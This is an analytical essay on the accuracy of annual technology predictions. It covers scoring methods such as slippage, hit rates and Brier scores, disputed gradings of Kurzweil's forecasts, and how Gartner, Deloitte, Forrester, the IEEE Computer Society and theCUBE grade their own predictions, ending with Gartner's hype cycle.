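# How accurate annual technology predictions have been, from IT trends to AI and the law

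## What annual technology predictions claim and how they are scored

An annual technology prediction is a claim about technology that appears in a yearly list or report, usually with a date one to five years ahead. The best-known ones come from research firms such as Gartner, IDC and Forrester, which sell advice to organisations that buy computers and software. Others come from consultancies such as Deloitte and professional bodies such as the IEEE Computer Society, an association of computing engineers and researchers. Vendors also make predictions about the markets they sell in.

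The readers of annual technology predictions are mostly managers who decide what their employers will buy. Gartner (2025) presents its yearly predictions as a "call to action" for chief information officers, the executives in charge of an organisation's computing. The audience was much the same in the 1990s. Technology managers paid high prices to hear analysts' forecasts at yearly conferences, according to Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* These managers need to know when a technology will arrive as well as whether it will, because buying too early can cost as much as buying too late.

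Some forecasters doubt that accuracy is the right test. Vanston argues in *better forecasts* that a forecast is worth whatever it adds to good decisions, and that the best forecasts often fail to come true because someone acted to prevent what they described. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) similarly treats accuracy as desirable but not necessary for a forecast to succeed. This reasoning suits warnings, but it is a weak defence of the typical annual prediction, because a manager who reads that a product will be ready in three years cannot make the vendor finish it sooner. The forecast's usefulness to that manager depends mostly on whether the date is right.

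### What a prediction can look like

The loosest predictions only name a trend. *These are Gartner's top strategic technology trends for 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Gartner announced the trends it believes organisations need to explore in the coming year. One is "speech reasoning models", voice systems that keep track of a speaker's context and intentions through a conversation and choose their next step accordingly. A summary from the Russian computing publisher Открытые системы, *В Gartner назвали главные технологические тенденции 2027 года* (2026), puts it in the group that Gartner considers relevant within one to three years. If some call centres use such systems in 2029 and most do not, whether Gartner was right depends on the grader's idea of relevance, because a trend's name sets no threshold. Graders can check little beyond whether the name appears in Gartner's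 later lists.

Predictions of a dated event are easier to score. In 1992 Gartner expected that by 1997 large enterprises would normally run ATM, a high-speed networking technology, all the way to the desktop. "Normally" is a little vague, but the forecast was wrong on any reasonable reading. Computerworld reported that by about 1998 Gartner itself thought cost would largely confine ATM to the trunk lines of networks for at least a few more years.

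A prediction that gives a percentage and a year looks more exact than other kinds, but often is not. In the mid-1990s, Gartner predicted that 30% of websites would have executable content, small programs that run inside the page, by 1999. Computerworld graded this prediction on the opinion of John Wood, a former president of the Australian Java user group, who thought it did not ring true. He may well have been right, but Computerworld gave no count of websites to compare with the 30%.

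Percentage predictions due at the end of December 2026 have the same problem. Gartner predicted in 2025 that "through 2026" half of the world's organisations would require "AI-free" skills assessments, because the use of generative AI was eroding critical thinking. To score this, someone would have to survey organisations worldwide, decide whether one test in one department counts, and establish why each organisation required the tests. APMdigest's *Gartner*, a trade-press summary of an earlier list, includes a prediction that through 2026, 20% of organisations will use AI to flatten their structure, "eliminating more than half of current middle management positions". This is ambiguous in another way. If it means half of the posts in those organisations, and the organisations are of average size, about a tenth of all middle-management posts would disappear. If it means half of all middle-management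 posts, the claim is five times as large.

Forecasts of market size are often the easiest to score, provided that somebody measures the market. In 1996 IDC predicted that world semiconductor sales would reach $300 billion within two years. Sales in 1998 were about $125 billion, so the forecast was 2.4 times the outcome. But some dollar forecasts are ambiguous. SiliconANGLE's *Gartner predicts AI will upend job markets* (2025) reports a forecast that AI will set off a "$58 billion shakeup" in the software market. That could mean revenue that changes hands, revenue at risk or new revenue, and a grader would need a different statistic for each.

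Any of these forms can express a capability forecast or an adoption forecast. A capability forecast is about what a technology will be able to do, while an adoption forecast is about how many people or firms will buy or use it, or how it will affect work. "Telephones will translate speech" is a capability forecast, and one working telephone is enough to confirm it. "People will commonly use telephones to translate speech" is an adoption forecast, so checking it requires a count of users. Forecasters and graders switch between the two kinds surprisingly often.

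### One prediction scored in full

In 1991 Gartner predicted that by 1994 most leading computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which are used to design software, would incorporate or support object-oriented technology. Object-oriented programs are built from self-contained units that each combine data with the operations on it. According to Computerworld, most of the leading tools did not incorporate the technology until 1998.

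The forecast horizon is the time between the making of a forecast and the date it names, here three years. Slippage is the time the event actually took, divided by the time the forecast allowed for it:

slippage = (1998 − 1991) / (1994 − 1991) = 7/3 ≈ 2.3

An event that arrives exactly on time has a slippage of 1. The figure is approximate because these dates give only the year, and the true value could be anywhere between 1.75 and 3.5, depending on the months.

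Whether a late event counts as a hit depends on how much lateness the grader allows. A fixed allowance of one year would be too generous for a forecast about next year and too strict for one about 2050, so it makes sense to scale the allowance to the horizon. The rule associated with *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) allows an error of up to 30% of the horizon, which is 0.9 years for the CASE prediction. The tools were four years late, so the forecast fails whichever months are chosen.

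The forecast was still right that object orientation was coming, but a manager who scheduled a project around it for 1994 had a long wait. The outcome date is also somewhat debatable. Gartner's wording was "incorporate or support", whereas the 1998 date refers to tools with object-oriented analysis, design, construction and deployment all built in, which is a stricter standard. A lenient grader might choose an earlier year, but probably not 1994, since Gartner itself conceded that it had badly overestimated the vendors' speed.

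The hit rate for a list of predictions is the share of scored predictions judged to have come true. Forecasters like to quote this figure, but it is easy to inflate. Computerworld pointed out that analysts can reach 100% by stating the obvious in general terms. In the 1990s, for example, they predicted that the market share of token ring, an older standard for office networks, would continue to drop, rather than declaring that it was finished.

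Average slippage leaves out the worst failures, because a predicted event that never happens has no slippage to calculate.

To avoid giving too much credit for easy predictions, scorers can compare each forecast with a baseline, a simple rival forecast such as "nothing changes" or "the trend continues". A useful forecast should be more accurate than the baseline. An expert forecast that is less accurate than "nothing changes" leaves its buyer worse informed, even if its reasoning was sensible. In 1996, IDC forecast that shipments of Novell's NetWare, then a leading system for office servers, would grow 25% in 1997. They fell 9.4%, so IDC was off by 34.4 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 9.4.

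Hit rates and slippage figures cover only the predictions a forecaster wrote down. They do not account for missed developments, which are important technologies that arrived without the forecaster having named them. For example, Meta Group, another research firm, left the World Wide Web out of the summary of global networking strategies for its 1993 conference. The free operating system Linux did not appear in IDC's printed briefing papers for 1996, but it rose from seventh to fourth place among operating systems over the following year.

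### Why probabilities matter, and why they are usually missing

Gartner did not say how sure it was about CASE tools. Had it done so, a grader could have used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. For an event that failed to happen by its date:

- at a stated 90%, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81
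- at a stated 50%, the score is (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

If the event had happened on time, the 90% forecast would have scored 0.01 and the 50% forecast would again have scored 0.25. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.25, so that score is a convenient baseline for forecasts made without any knowledge.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they actually believe, which a plain hit rate does not. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better. Any other figure besides 70% also gives a worse expected score.

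Most industry predictions include no probability, so nobody can score them this way. Readers can easily mistake the percentages in them for probabilities. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030, 80% of organisations with public-facing AI will have suffered a "cost exhaustion attack", in which an attacker deliberately runs up the victim's AI bill. The 80% is a share of organisations, and Gartner does not give the probability that the share will reach that level. A grader could assume certainty, but then every miss would score a full 1, and the firm could reasonably reply that it never claimed to be certain.

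Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and found that most gave no degree of confidence, or only a word such as "likely". Without numerical probabilities, readers can't judge a forecaster's calibration. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if each forecast carried a 50% probability, but badly overconfident if each carried 90%. The review also warns against comparing Brier scores across subjects, since people who forecast sports or the weather have far more data than people who forecast rare disasters.

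### Two gradings of Ray Kurzweil

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil doesn't publish annual lists, but he has put dates on many predictions, and several people have graded them. The results show how much a score depends on the grader. In his essay *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", for a total of 127, or 86%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis later repeated the 86% figure and pointed to a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia. The engineer Dan Luu scored that list and judged 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate, or 7%, to be true.

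Part of the gap arises because the two men graded different sets of predictions. Kurzweil's 147 come from one book and one target year, while the Wikipedia list drew on several books and ran to 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) offers a fairer comparison. It split the 2009 predictions from the same book into 172 statements and had volunteers rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. In one group, 42% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", and in a second group 30% were. So with the book held fixed, changing the grader lowered Kurzweil's score by 44 to 56 percentage points.

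Luu required every part of a prediction to hold. One prediction was that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. He marked it false because only the book-sized ones existed in any real sense. Kurzweil marked a nearly identical prediction "essentially correct", citing e-readers, a wrist computer and a music player not much larger than a credit card. He also counted as correct a prediction that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. His evidence included a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, along with better examples.

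Scoring disputes often concern the difference between what a technology can do and how widely people use it. Kurzweil had predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech. In support, he cited translation apps that came out during 2009, one of which later topped the iPhone chart in Japan within days of its launch there. The apps showed that phones could translate speech, but they were weak evidence of common use, and a commenter on Armstrong's results complained that Kurzweil seemed to call a thing "common" once it was on sale. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* makes a related objection to his claim that computers would disappear by 2010. It argues that if he did not mean this literally, he was predicting only that devices would get smarter, smaller and more popular, which few people doubted.

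Self-grading, in which the person or firm that made the predictions also scores them, encourages generous scoring, even from people who explain how they scored. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, the futurist Andy Hines reviewed 107 forecasts for 2025 that he had helped to write in the 1990s. One was that energy use per head in advanced nations would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. He marked it "on track", while noting that it would not happen if present trends continued. Gartner has also graded itself, in an internal review of its 1992 planning assumptions.

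Scores also depend on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be predominantly conventional. Armstrong's list treated this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so the passage scored 50% even though its only interesting claim was wrong. The few hits Luu found also included some uninteresting claims, such as the prediction that the world economy would not collapse. Armstrong thought that even a 30% success rate was well above chance, but nobody had set a baseline, and when readers asked what the chance rate was, he called it a subjective impression.

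Kurzweil defends his record by saying that critics pick out a handful of failures and ignore the rest. That is true of some reviews, but not of those that grade a whole list. Outside graders may also be unaware of the latest products, and a commenter on Armstrong's results suggested testing for this. Kurzweil's main argument is that he set his predictions by decade, and that his critics had expected them to come true decades or centuries late, or never, rather than just a few years late. He calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it is likely to come true within the next year or two.

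Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. When he reviewed his predictions, IBM was building one to start work in 2012. The 30% rule allows a ten-year prediction to be three years late, so a machine delivered on that schedule would just qualify, and the critic who called the prediction "laughably wrong" was too harsh. But lateness accounts for only 12 of his 147 predictions, or 8 of the 86 percentage points in his score. The other 78 points come from predictions that he says had fully come true by the end of 2009, and the dispute over those is about what their wording meant.

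## Forecasters who grade themselves: Gartner, Deloitte, Forrester and the IEEE Computer Society

Several organisations that publish annual predictions also publish scores for them. The percentages run from 67% to 94%, and the overall letter grades are mostly Bs, with an occasional A. The scores are hard to compare because some organisations count correct predictions, some average marks out of ten, and Forrester discusses a few examples without calculating a rate. In nearly every case, the forecasters or their colleagues do the grading.

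### Gartner and Nucleus Research count their hits

In 1997 Gartner's staff reviewed 400 "strategic planning assumptions" from 1992, its term for forecasts that clients can build plans on, and judged 71% of them accurate, according to Computerworld. Accuracy ranged from 68% for enterprise applications and application development to 73% for platforms and operating systems. Computerworld did not report how the staff scored late or partly correct forecasts. Scores can depend heavily on the grading, and Kurzweil's changed by more than 40 points when a different grader assessed his predictions.

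Gartner took its 71% hit rate as a sign that it had struck the right balance between stating the obvious and making tougher long-term calls. It could have scored higher with safer predictions that were less useful to its clients, but a hit rate alone can't show the mix of easy and hard predictions. If half of the 400 assumptions were near-certainties, of which 95% came true, and the other half were hard calls, of which 47% came true, Gartner would have had 190 + 94 = 284 hits, or 71%. It would expect the same total from 400 moderately hard calls, each with a 71% chance of being right. With the mixed list, clients would have done about as well tossing a coin on the hard questions, which are the ones worth paying for.

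Avondale Business School, in Australia, later cited a higher figure, telling its readers that Gartner's analysts were worth listening to because "they have a 78% accuracy rate". It gave no period or method for the figure, which can only have described older predictions, because the ten strategic predictions it was introducing covered the next three to five years. Some of the new predictions would be hard to grade, such as the claim that by 2020 algorithms would alter the behaviour of billions of workers "in a positive way".

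Nucleus Research, a rival analyst firm, claims the highest accuracy rate. Campbell (2015), in *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge*, wrote that 94.2% of the firm's 120 predictions over 12 years had been accurate, which works out at 113 hits and 7 misses. He complained that he had yet to see a track record from Gartner, IDC or Forrester, and challenged them to publish one. The challenge was fair, but his post includes neither the list of 120 predictions nor the rule for scoring them.

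Campbell also called the predictions "bold", which is hard to reconcile with how many were scored as correct. If an informed outsider would have given each prediction an 80% chance, and the outcomes were independent, the probability of 113 or more hits would be about 1 in 90,000. Technology markets tend to rise and fall together, so the outcomes weren't fully independent and the true probability would be somewhat higher. Even so, safe predictions or lenient scoring seem much more likely explanations than such accurate foresight.

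### Deloitte's marks out of ten

Deloitte's *TMT Predictions 2014 Report Card* counts 13 of 14 predictions about technology, media and telecommunications (93%) as on target. But Duncan Stewart, who directed research on those industries at Deloitte Canada, put that year's figure at 79%. In ITBusiness.ca's *Deloitte gives itself an ‘A’ for 2015 predictions* (2016), he blamed the 79% on one "really bad prediction", that eVisits were about to become common in Canada. In an eVisit, patients submit an electronic form instead of seeing a doctor. Deloitte had badly overestimated how many Americans already did this, and Stewart recalled that the prediction scored about one out of ten.

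Both figures could be right if Deloitte counted hits for the report card and averaged marks for the other score. Assuming that the same 14 predictions carried equal weight, an average of 7.9 with a single mark of 1 means that the other 13 averaged

(14 × 7.9 − 1) / 13 ≈ 8.4

Deloitte's typical "hit" was about 84% right by its own marking. A reader who saw only the report card would have thought the year had gone better than Deloitte's researchers thought it had.

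For 2015 Stewart expected a record of more than 86%, after scores above 80% in 2011, 2012 and 2013. Deloitte had made 13 predictions, and ITBusiness.ca went through nine of them with him. At least two had missed. Deloitte had forecast that more than 500 nanosatellites, which weigh between 1 and 10 kg, would be in orbit by the end of the year, but there were fewer. It had also forecast that 5% of the 600 million or more people whose phones could make contactless payments would use them in shops at least monthly. The actual share appeared to be 3% or 4%, though Stewart remembered the forecast as 15% or 20%.

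With two misses in 13 predictions, a plain count gives at most 85%, so a score above 86% requires partial credit. Stewart's defence of the satellite forecast suggests that a miss might earn some for being less wrong than other forecasts. He said Deloitte had been "the most pessimistic in the world" and was still too high.

Some of the hits also rest on thin evidence. Deloitte predicted that manufacturers would ship a billion wireless devices for the "internet of things" in 2015, mostly for business use. Stewart confirmed the part about business use, but ITBusiness.ca's article includes no count of shipments. The firm did well when it doubted the hype. It correctly predicted that phone batteries would improve by no more than 5%, that drones would remain a niche product and that 3D printing would not put a factory in every home. These predictions were useful to clients in 2015, though assuming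 that little changes in a year would have worked about as well.

ITCandor, a small analyst firm, also marks its forecasts out of ten. In its *2022 predictions assessment*, it gave itself an average of 67% and called this "another poor year". Its forecast that manufacturers would ship more than 4 zettabytes of data storage earned two marks, because the total fell to 2 zettabytes.

Deloitte Australia's predictions report for 2026, *2026年澳大利亚TMT预测* (2026), describes five predictions from its previous edition as "directionally accurate or materially correct". Deloitte Australia (2025) had advertised that edition as covering nearly 50 trends. The report's review also discusses a forecast that data centres will use 8% of Australia's electricity by 2030, which nobody can confirm yet.

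Deloitte conceded that agentic AI had developed faster than its models anticipated, which is an unusual direction for a miss. Agentic systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and Deloitte had expected Australian organisations to be cautious about them. theCUBE Research, the analyst arm of the technology publisher SiliconANGLE, had similarly predicted that security and privacy concerns would slow the adoption of agents in 2025. It gave itself an A- in SiliconANGLE's *Grading our 2025 enterprise technology predictions* (2025), because surveys showed that most firms still used AI under human guidance. Both verdicts may be defensible, since Deloitte's explanation is largely about how quickly the technology improved, while theCUBE looked at how much autonomy firms allowed it.

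### What Computerworld found from outside

In 1998 Computerworld's journalists reviewed predictions that Gartner, IDC and, to a much lesser extent, Meta Group had made at their annual briefings earlier in the decade. The journalists chose which predictions to review and didn't calculate a hit rate, so their article can't be used to confirm or refute Gartner's 71%. It is more useful for finding where the forecasts went wrong.

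The firms were least accurate in their numerical forecasts. IDC badly overestimated NetWare's growth and the chip market. It also expected Windows NT, Microsoft's competitor to NetWare, to ship 150,000 fewer units than NetWare in 1997, but NT overtook NetWare that year. IDC forecast 16% growth in information technology spending in the Asia-Pacific region in 1997–98, but spending fell 26%.

The Asian financial crisis, which Computerworld noted the World Bank had also missed, explains much of the regional error and part of the error on chips. It doesn't excuse the error on NetWare, because IDC was forecasting exactly the contest between NetWare and NT. It also doesn't explain Meta Group's omission of the World Wide Web in 1993.

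Computerworld also praised much of the firms' work. They "generally did an outstanding job" on established subjects such as mainframes and storage, and they were early to spot the shift to client/server systems, which divide work between desktop machines and central ones. Gartner's explanation of why companies would outsource their computing, and do so selectively, held up well. In 1996 Gartner also told clients that network computers, stripped-down office machines that Oracle was promoting, would appeal to only a small fraction of office workers. Shipments in 1998 were around 450,000, well below earlier expectations, and Oracle's chief executive admitted that the machines hadn't taken off.

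Other correct forecasts were of little use. In 1996 Gartner warned that more than half of the vendors in the market would close or be bought within five years, and Digital Equipment Corporation merged with Compaq soon afterwards. The warning would probably count as a hit in a self-assessment, but as Computerworld pointed out, it was too vague to help anyone decide whether to upgrade Digital's machines.

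Computerworld found that the analysts excelled at forecasting established technologies but were markedly less impressive on new or fast-changing ones. In Gartner's own study, the best and worst categories were only five points apart. The gap may be small because Gartner sorted its assumptions by subject. Mainframes and Windows NT are both platforms, so a category rate of 73% could combine very good forecasts about the old technology with mediocre ones about the new.

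### Forrester's selected hits and misses

Each autumn Forrester reviews some of its predictions for the current year, shortly before it releases the next set. Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025) covers six:

| Prediction for 2025 | Verdict | Forrester's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok will avoid a US ban or sale | Hit | No ban so far; the government extended the sale deadline to mid-December |
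| Three in four companies that build ambitious AI agent systems on their own will fail | Hit | An MIT report on returns from generative AI |
| Starlink will double its subscribers to 6 million | Hit | More than 6 million by early June |
| Fewer than 20% of enterprises will bet on product-led growth | Hit | 13% in a Forrester survey, down from 25% |
| 30% more chief information officers at large firms will take charge of the chief data officer | Miss | The share fell |
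| Big cloud companies will miss their emissions goals, but improve on the previous year | Miss | No improvement so far |

The Starlink prediction is the clearest success, because company officials supplied a number that Forrester could compare with its own. The full prediction also said that Starlink would sign resale agreements with at least five large telecoms companies, and Forrester could name six. Starlink had also doubled its subscribers the year before, so assuming that the trend would continue gives the same 6 million, although Forrester called the prediction bold.

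Product-led growth is a strategy in which a company wins customers through things like easy sign-up and in-app messages, and relies less on salespeople. Here Forrester asked marketers the same question two years in a row and reported both answers. That is good evidence, although choosing a marketing priority isn't quite the same as betting on it.

Forrester's verdict on AI agents is much weaker. The company predicted a failure rate for companies that build agent systems on their own, and stressed that "on their own" were the key words. As evidence it cited the MIT report's finding that 95% of organisations investing in generative AI were getting no return, and estimated that agents were "in the same ballpark". But the 95% includes organisations that bought their software from vendors, so it can't show whether self-built systems fail more often than purchased ones. It also measures return,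 and a system can work as designed and still earn nothing in its first year.

Forrester added that most agents in use run on vendors' platforms. This gives the general idea some support, but the same would be true if few companies had tried to build their own. Forrester may well have been right, but it hadn't shown that. To score the prediction, someone would have to find a group of companies that started such projects and count how many gave up.

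TikTok's future was still undecided when Forrester's Sharyn Leaver posted the review on 1 October 2025, with three months of the year left. A sale was reportedly being arranged. Early grading favours predictions that something won't happen, because they look correct until the event happens.

Forrester's prediction that "thirty percent more" chief data officers would report to the chief information officer was ambiguous. The share was 39% in 2024, so the prediction could mean a rise to 51%, or a rise of 30 percentage points to 69%. Forrester's comment that it had expected the total almost to double fits only the larger figure. The share fell, so the prediction was wrong on either reading, but if the share had risen, the verdict could have depended on which reading was used.

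Forrester graded its emissions prediction strictly. The cloud companies missed their goals, as predicted, but the expected improvement hadn't come, so Forrester counted the whole prediction as a miss. It had been more lenient three years earlier with another two-part prediction, which said that European politicians would give up on a sovereign European cloud but that the standards of GAIA-X, a European data-sharing project, would "conquer the world". Forrester (2022) reported that no meaningful services had launched on GAIA-X but still counted the prediction as a hit, because foreign cloud companies had teamed up with European firms to meet European security standards.

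Other predictions were also marked correct on evidence that measured something different. Forrester had predicted that 60% of employees would receive training in prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI systems). Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2024?* (2024) supports this with the finding that 61% of information workers had received "some degree of training on how to use AI for work", which need not have covered prompt engineering. The 2022 review confirmed a prediction that customers would want to keep over half of pandemic-era *services*, but its evidence was that over half of digital banking *customers* would go on using digital services.

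Forrester reports its misses as well as its hits. In its 2024 review it admitted that "bullishness on AI" had led it to predict a 50% boost to productivity and creative problem-solving, when the actual effect was nowhere near that. Its reviews of 2022, 2024 and 2025 list 11 hits, 7 misses and one prediction still undecided. The hit rate among the 18 decided predictions is 61%, but Forrester doesn't claim this as its overall accuracy, and readers shouldn't treat it as such, because the reviews cover only "some of" the predictions and Forrester chose which. The sample is also small. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* (2025) describes reports on 29 roles, regions and industries, so even one prediction per report would far outnumber the six or so covered in each review.

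Forrester released its predictions for 2027 in October 2026. In early November, its blog page featured them but listed no review of its predictions for 2026.

### What the IEEE Computer Society's grades measure

The IEEE Computer Society gives its lists of predictions letter grades. *IEEE CS Grades 2018 Technology Predictions* (2018) gave the 2018 list a B, after an A- for 2017. The society awarded a B- for 2020 (IEEE Computer Society, 2020) and another for 2021, according to CIO Influence's *Computing Experts Release Scorecard for IEEE Computer Society’s 2021 Tech Predictions*. The grade fell to B/C in IEEE Computer Society (2022), then rose to A/B in IEEE Computer Society (2023) and to an A in the society's *Success in the Rear View* (2024).

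The IEEE Computer Society discloses that its forecasters graded their own predictions in 2018 and 2022. They first marked the predictions individually, then discussed the averages and settled on a final grade. They also explained their marks, so readers can score the predictions again more strictly. For four of the ten predictions for 2018, the forecasters conceded that the expected progress hadn't come: digital currencies (C-), virtual and augmented reality (B-), policies on privacy and liability (C+) and the use of AI in cybersecurity (C). Counting those four as misses leaves at most six out of ten, which sounds worse than a B.

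The grading scale is lenient. The committee gave delivery drones a B/C for 2020 while admitting that it "didn't see the wide-scale adoption that we had predicted". In 2022 it classed the commoditisation of space technology as "unsuccessful" but still gave it a C+. The lowest mark for success in the 2018, 2020 and 2022 lists was a D+, for non-fungible tokens, which are tradable digital certificates of ownership.

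More recently, the predictions themselves have been grades. Abedi, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Technology Predictions 2025*, grade 22 technologies on their likely success during the year, from an A- for the deployment of large language models to a C+ for computing in space. They also grade each technology's impact on humanity, maturity and market adoption. A B+ for autonomous driving is not tied to any event that could either happen or not. Later in the year, the committee grades the technologies again and compares the two sets of grades.

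This is how the 2024 list got its A. The committee's chair, Dejan Milojicic, reported that predictions for 20 of the 21 technologies had "varied by less than one standard deviation". The A therefore mainly measures how little the committee changed its mind between January and October. If its members rated a technology B in both months, the prediction counts as accurate, even if B was wrong both times. Events do influence the October marks. The metaverse, for example, lost ground in 2024 on both technical progress and adoption. But a committee that overrates a technology in January will probably still overrate it in October, and its members know what marks they gave before.

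One standard deviation also looks like a generous allowance. If it refers to the spread of members' marks, which the 2025 report treats as a sign of confidence, then to count as an error, the 46 committee members' average opinion would have to move by about as much as a typical member differs from the group. That is a large change for so many people in nine months. The rule would also be more lenient when members were uncertain, because the more they disagreed in January, the further their average could move without counting as an error.

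Each technology seems to count about equally toward the grade, whatever its importance. In 2023 the committee listed "unusually high growth of generative AI", the most consequential change in computing that year, among the largest differences from its predictions. It still gave its predictions an A/B, one of the highest grades in its history.

The grades also don't separate capability forecasts from adoption forecasts very well, although the committee asks about technical success and market adoption separately. For 2023, the two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.88 across technologies, where 1 would mean that they moved together perfectly. Successful technologies may spread that quickly, but it seems at least as likely that members formed one general impression of each technology and based both marks on it.

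The letter grades also don't mean the same thing every year. For the 2024 list, C meant average and D meant low potential, but when IEEE announced the 2025 list, it defined B as average and C as low. IEEE said at the time that the society planned to publish a scorecard for the 2025 predictions. IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE Reveals 2026 Predictions for Top Technology Trends* (2026) announced the 2026 list without giving a grade for the 2025 one.

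### Marking down the easy calls

theCUBE Research comes closer than the others to meeting the objection that easy predictions inflate a score. It grades all ten of its main predictions, tries to make them testable and sometimes deducts marks for lack of difficulty. In SiliconANGLE's *Grading our 2024 enterprise technology predictions* (2024), it took points off a correct forecast that cybersecurity would be a top spending priority, because that was "a low bar". It also took points off for failing to foresee the rise of agentic AI, which is the only penalty for a missed development in any of these self-assessments.

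Self-assigned grades are still subjective, and they can evidently be too harsh as well as too lenient. theCUBE predicted that public cloud revenue would pass $1 trillion in 2025, estimated the outcome at about $980 billion and gave itself a B-. That is a miss on a yes-or-no test, but the revenue forecast was off by only 2%. theCUBE gave itself a C- for predicting that AI would not kill jobs in 2025. Its survey data mostly supported that prediction, but headlines about graduates struggling to find work did not.

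theCUBE also asked ChatGPT to grade the 2024 predictions. ChatGPT gave an A- overall, and gave it again when asked to allow for difficulty. It awarded a B+ to a predicted revival of mergers and stock market listings that theCUBE itself called "a bust". ChatGPT had no reputation to protect, so self-interest can't be the only source of generous marks.

theCUBE called its own 2024 result "a solid B" at the time. A year later, when it gave its 2025 predictions a B-, it described this as better than the C+ of the year before. The C+ may refer to another of the several sets of predictions that theCUBE publishes. Otherwise, an apparent improvement was really a decline.

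Outside graders can also start from the events that mattered and check whether forecasts named them. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026) did this for 135 year-ahead outlooks and found that only 16% named the event that went on to move markets. Those outlooks covered finance and politics, so the figure doesn't apply to technology. But the hit rates from Gartner, Nucleus Research and Deloitte include no such test, so Gartner could have missed the World Wide Web completely in 1992 and still reported 71%.

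## Technologies followed from year to year: Gartner's trend lists and hype cycle, and the Horizon Report

When a forecaster estimates every year how far a technology is from ordinary use, readers can compare the estimates without relying on anyone's grades for accuracy. A technology said to be five years away in 2015 should be four years away in 2016. If the expected date keeps getting later, or the forecaster drops the technology before it comes into ordinary use, the earlier forecasts were probably wrong. This check works on Gartner's hype cycle and on the Horizon Report, a yearly report about technology in education. It works less well on Gartner's lists of "strategic technology trends", because most of the entries have no date.

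### What the hype cycle forecasts

The hype cycle is a chart that Gartner has published since 1995. It places emerging technologies along a single curve, which rises to a peak, drops sharply and then climbs more slowly to a plateau. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe the five stages roughly like this:

1. **Technology trigger:** a breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, usually before any usable product exists.
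2. **Peak of inflated expectations:** press coverage and the number of vendors grow quickly, although the products are expensive and awkward.
3. **Trough of disillusionment:** early trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and vendors close or merge.
4. **Slope of enlightenment:** companies work out what the technology is good for, and better products appear.
5. **Plateau of productivity:** mainstream adoption begins.

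Gartner puts the start of the plateau at about 30% adoption by the technology's target audience. Adoption is often well below 5% at the start of the slope, so in Gartner's model most of the excitement and disappointment come while very few people use the technology.

The curve predicts only the order of events. Gartner adds a forecast of timing by labelling each technology with how long it should take to reach the plateau. According to SmartData Collective, the labels on the 2012 chart ranged from less than two years to more than ten, and a separate label marked technologies expected to become obsolete before reaching the plateau.

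In August 2023, for example, Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle and labeled it two to five years from mainstream adoption, the trade publication BigDATAwire (2023) reported. That forecast puts mainstream adoption between August 2025 and August 2028. Under the rule that allows an error of up to 30% of the horizon, a grader would accept any date from early 2025 to early 2030, a window too wide for a buyer to plan much around.

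The grader would also have to decide who the target audience is, because 30% of office workers might use a chatbot years before 30% of companies run anything important on one. The positions on the curve are also judgements, which Gartner's analysts make by consensus. In the early stages, they rely more on the amount of hype than on the maturity of the technology.

Linden and Fenn expected most technologies to go through the whole hype cycle in five to eight years, "fast-track" ones in two to four, and "long-fuse" ones in one or two decades. Object orientation, one of their slow examples, took 10 to 15 years to get from research organisations into mainstream software development. In 1991 Gartner had given the makers of CASE tools three years to adopt object orientation.

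Gartner presents the chart mainly as an aid to buying decisions. Out-Law quotes Jackie Fenn, who created it, as saying that the first one appealed so strongly to technology planners that they asked for an update the next year. Linden and Fenn's main lesson was that companies shouldn't buy a technology just because it is fashionable, or ignore it just because it has disappointed people. This is sensible advice whether or not the curve is accurate. They also recommended other tools for ranking technologies inside a company.

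But they also wrote that the hype cycle establishes an expectation that "most technologies will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, which is an empirical claim. Gartner has since become more careful. In its *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a speaker says that a technology in the trough "might actually reach" the plateau.

### Do technologies follow the curve?

The 2003 guide allows so many exceptions that its claim is hard to test. Fast-track technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, among them artificial intelligence, keep cycling between enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghost" technologies work but attract too little interest. Others split, merge, become part of other products or die out before they reach the plateau.

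Video on demand was one of the ghosts, but it has since become an ordinary way to watch television. Linden and Fenn had allowed for ghosts to re-emerge, so their scheme fits this outcome as well as it would have if video on demand had never recovered.

For a long time there was little independent evidence either way. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) proposes a theoretical basis for the curve, but reports that researchers had had little success verifying the curve.

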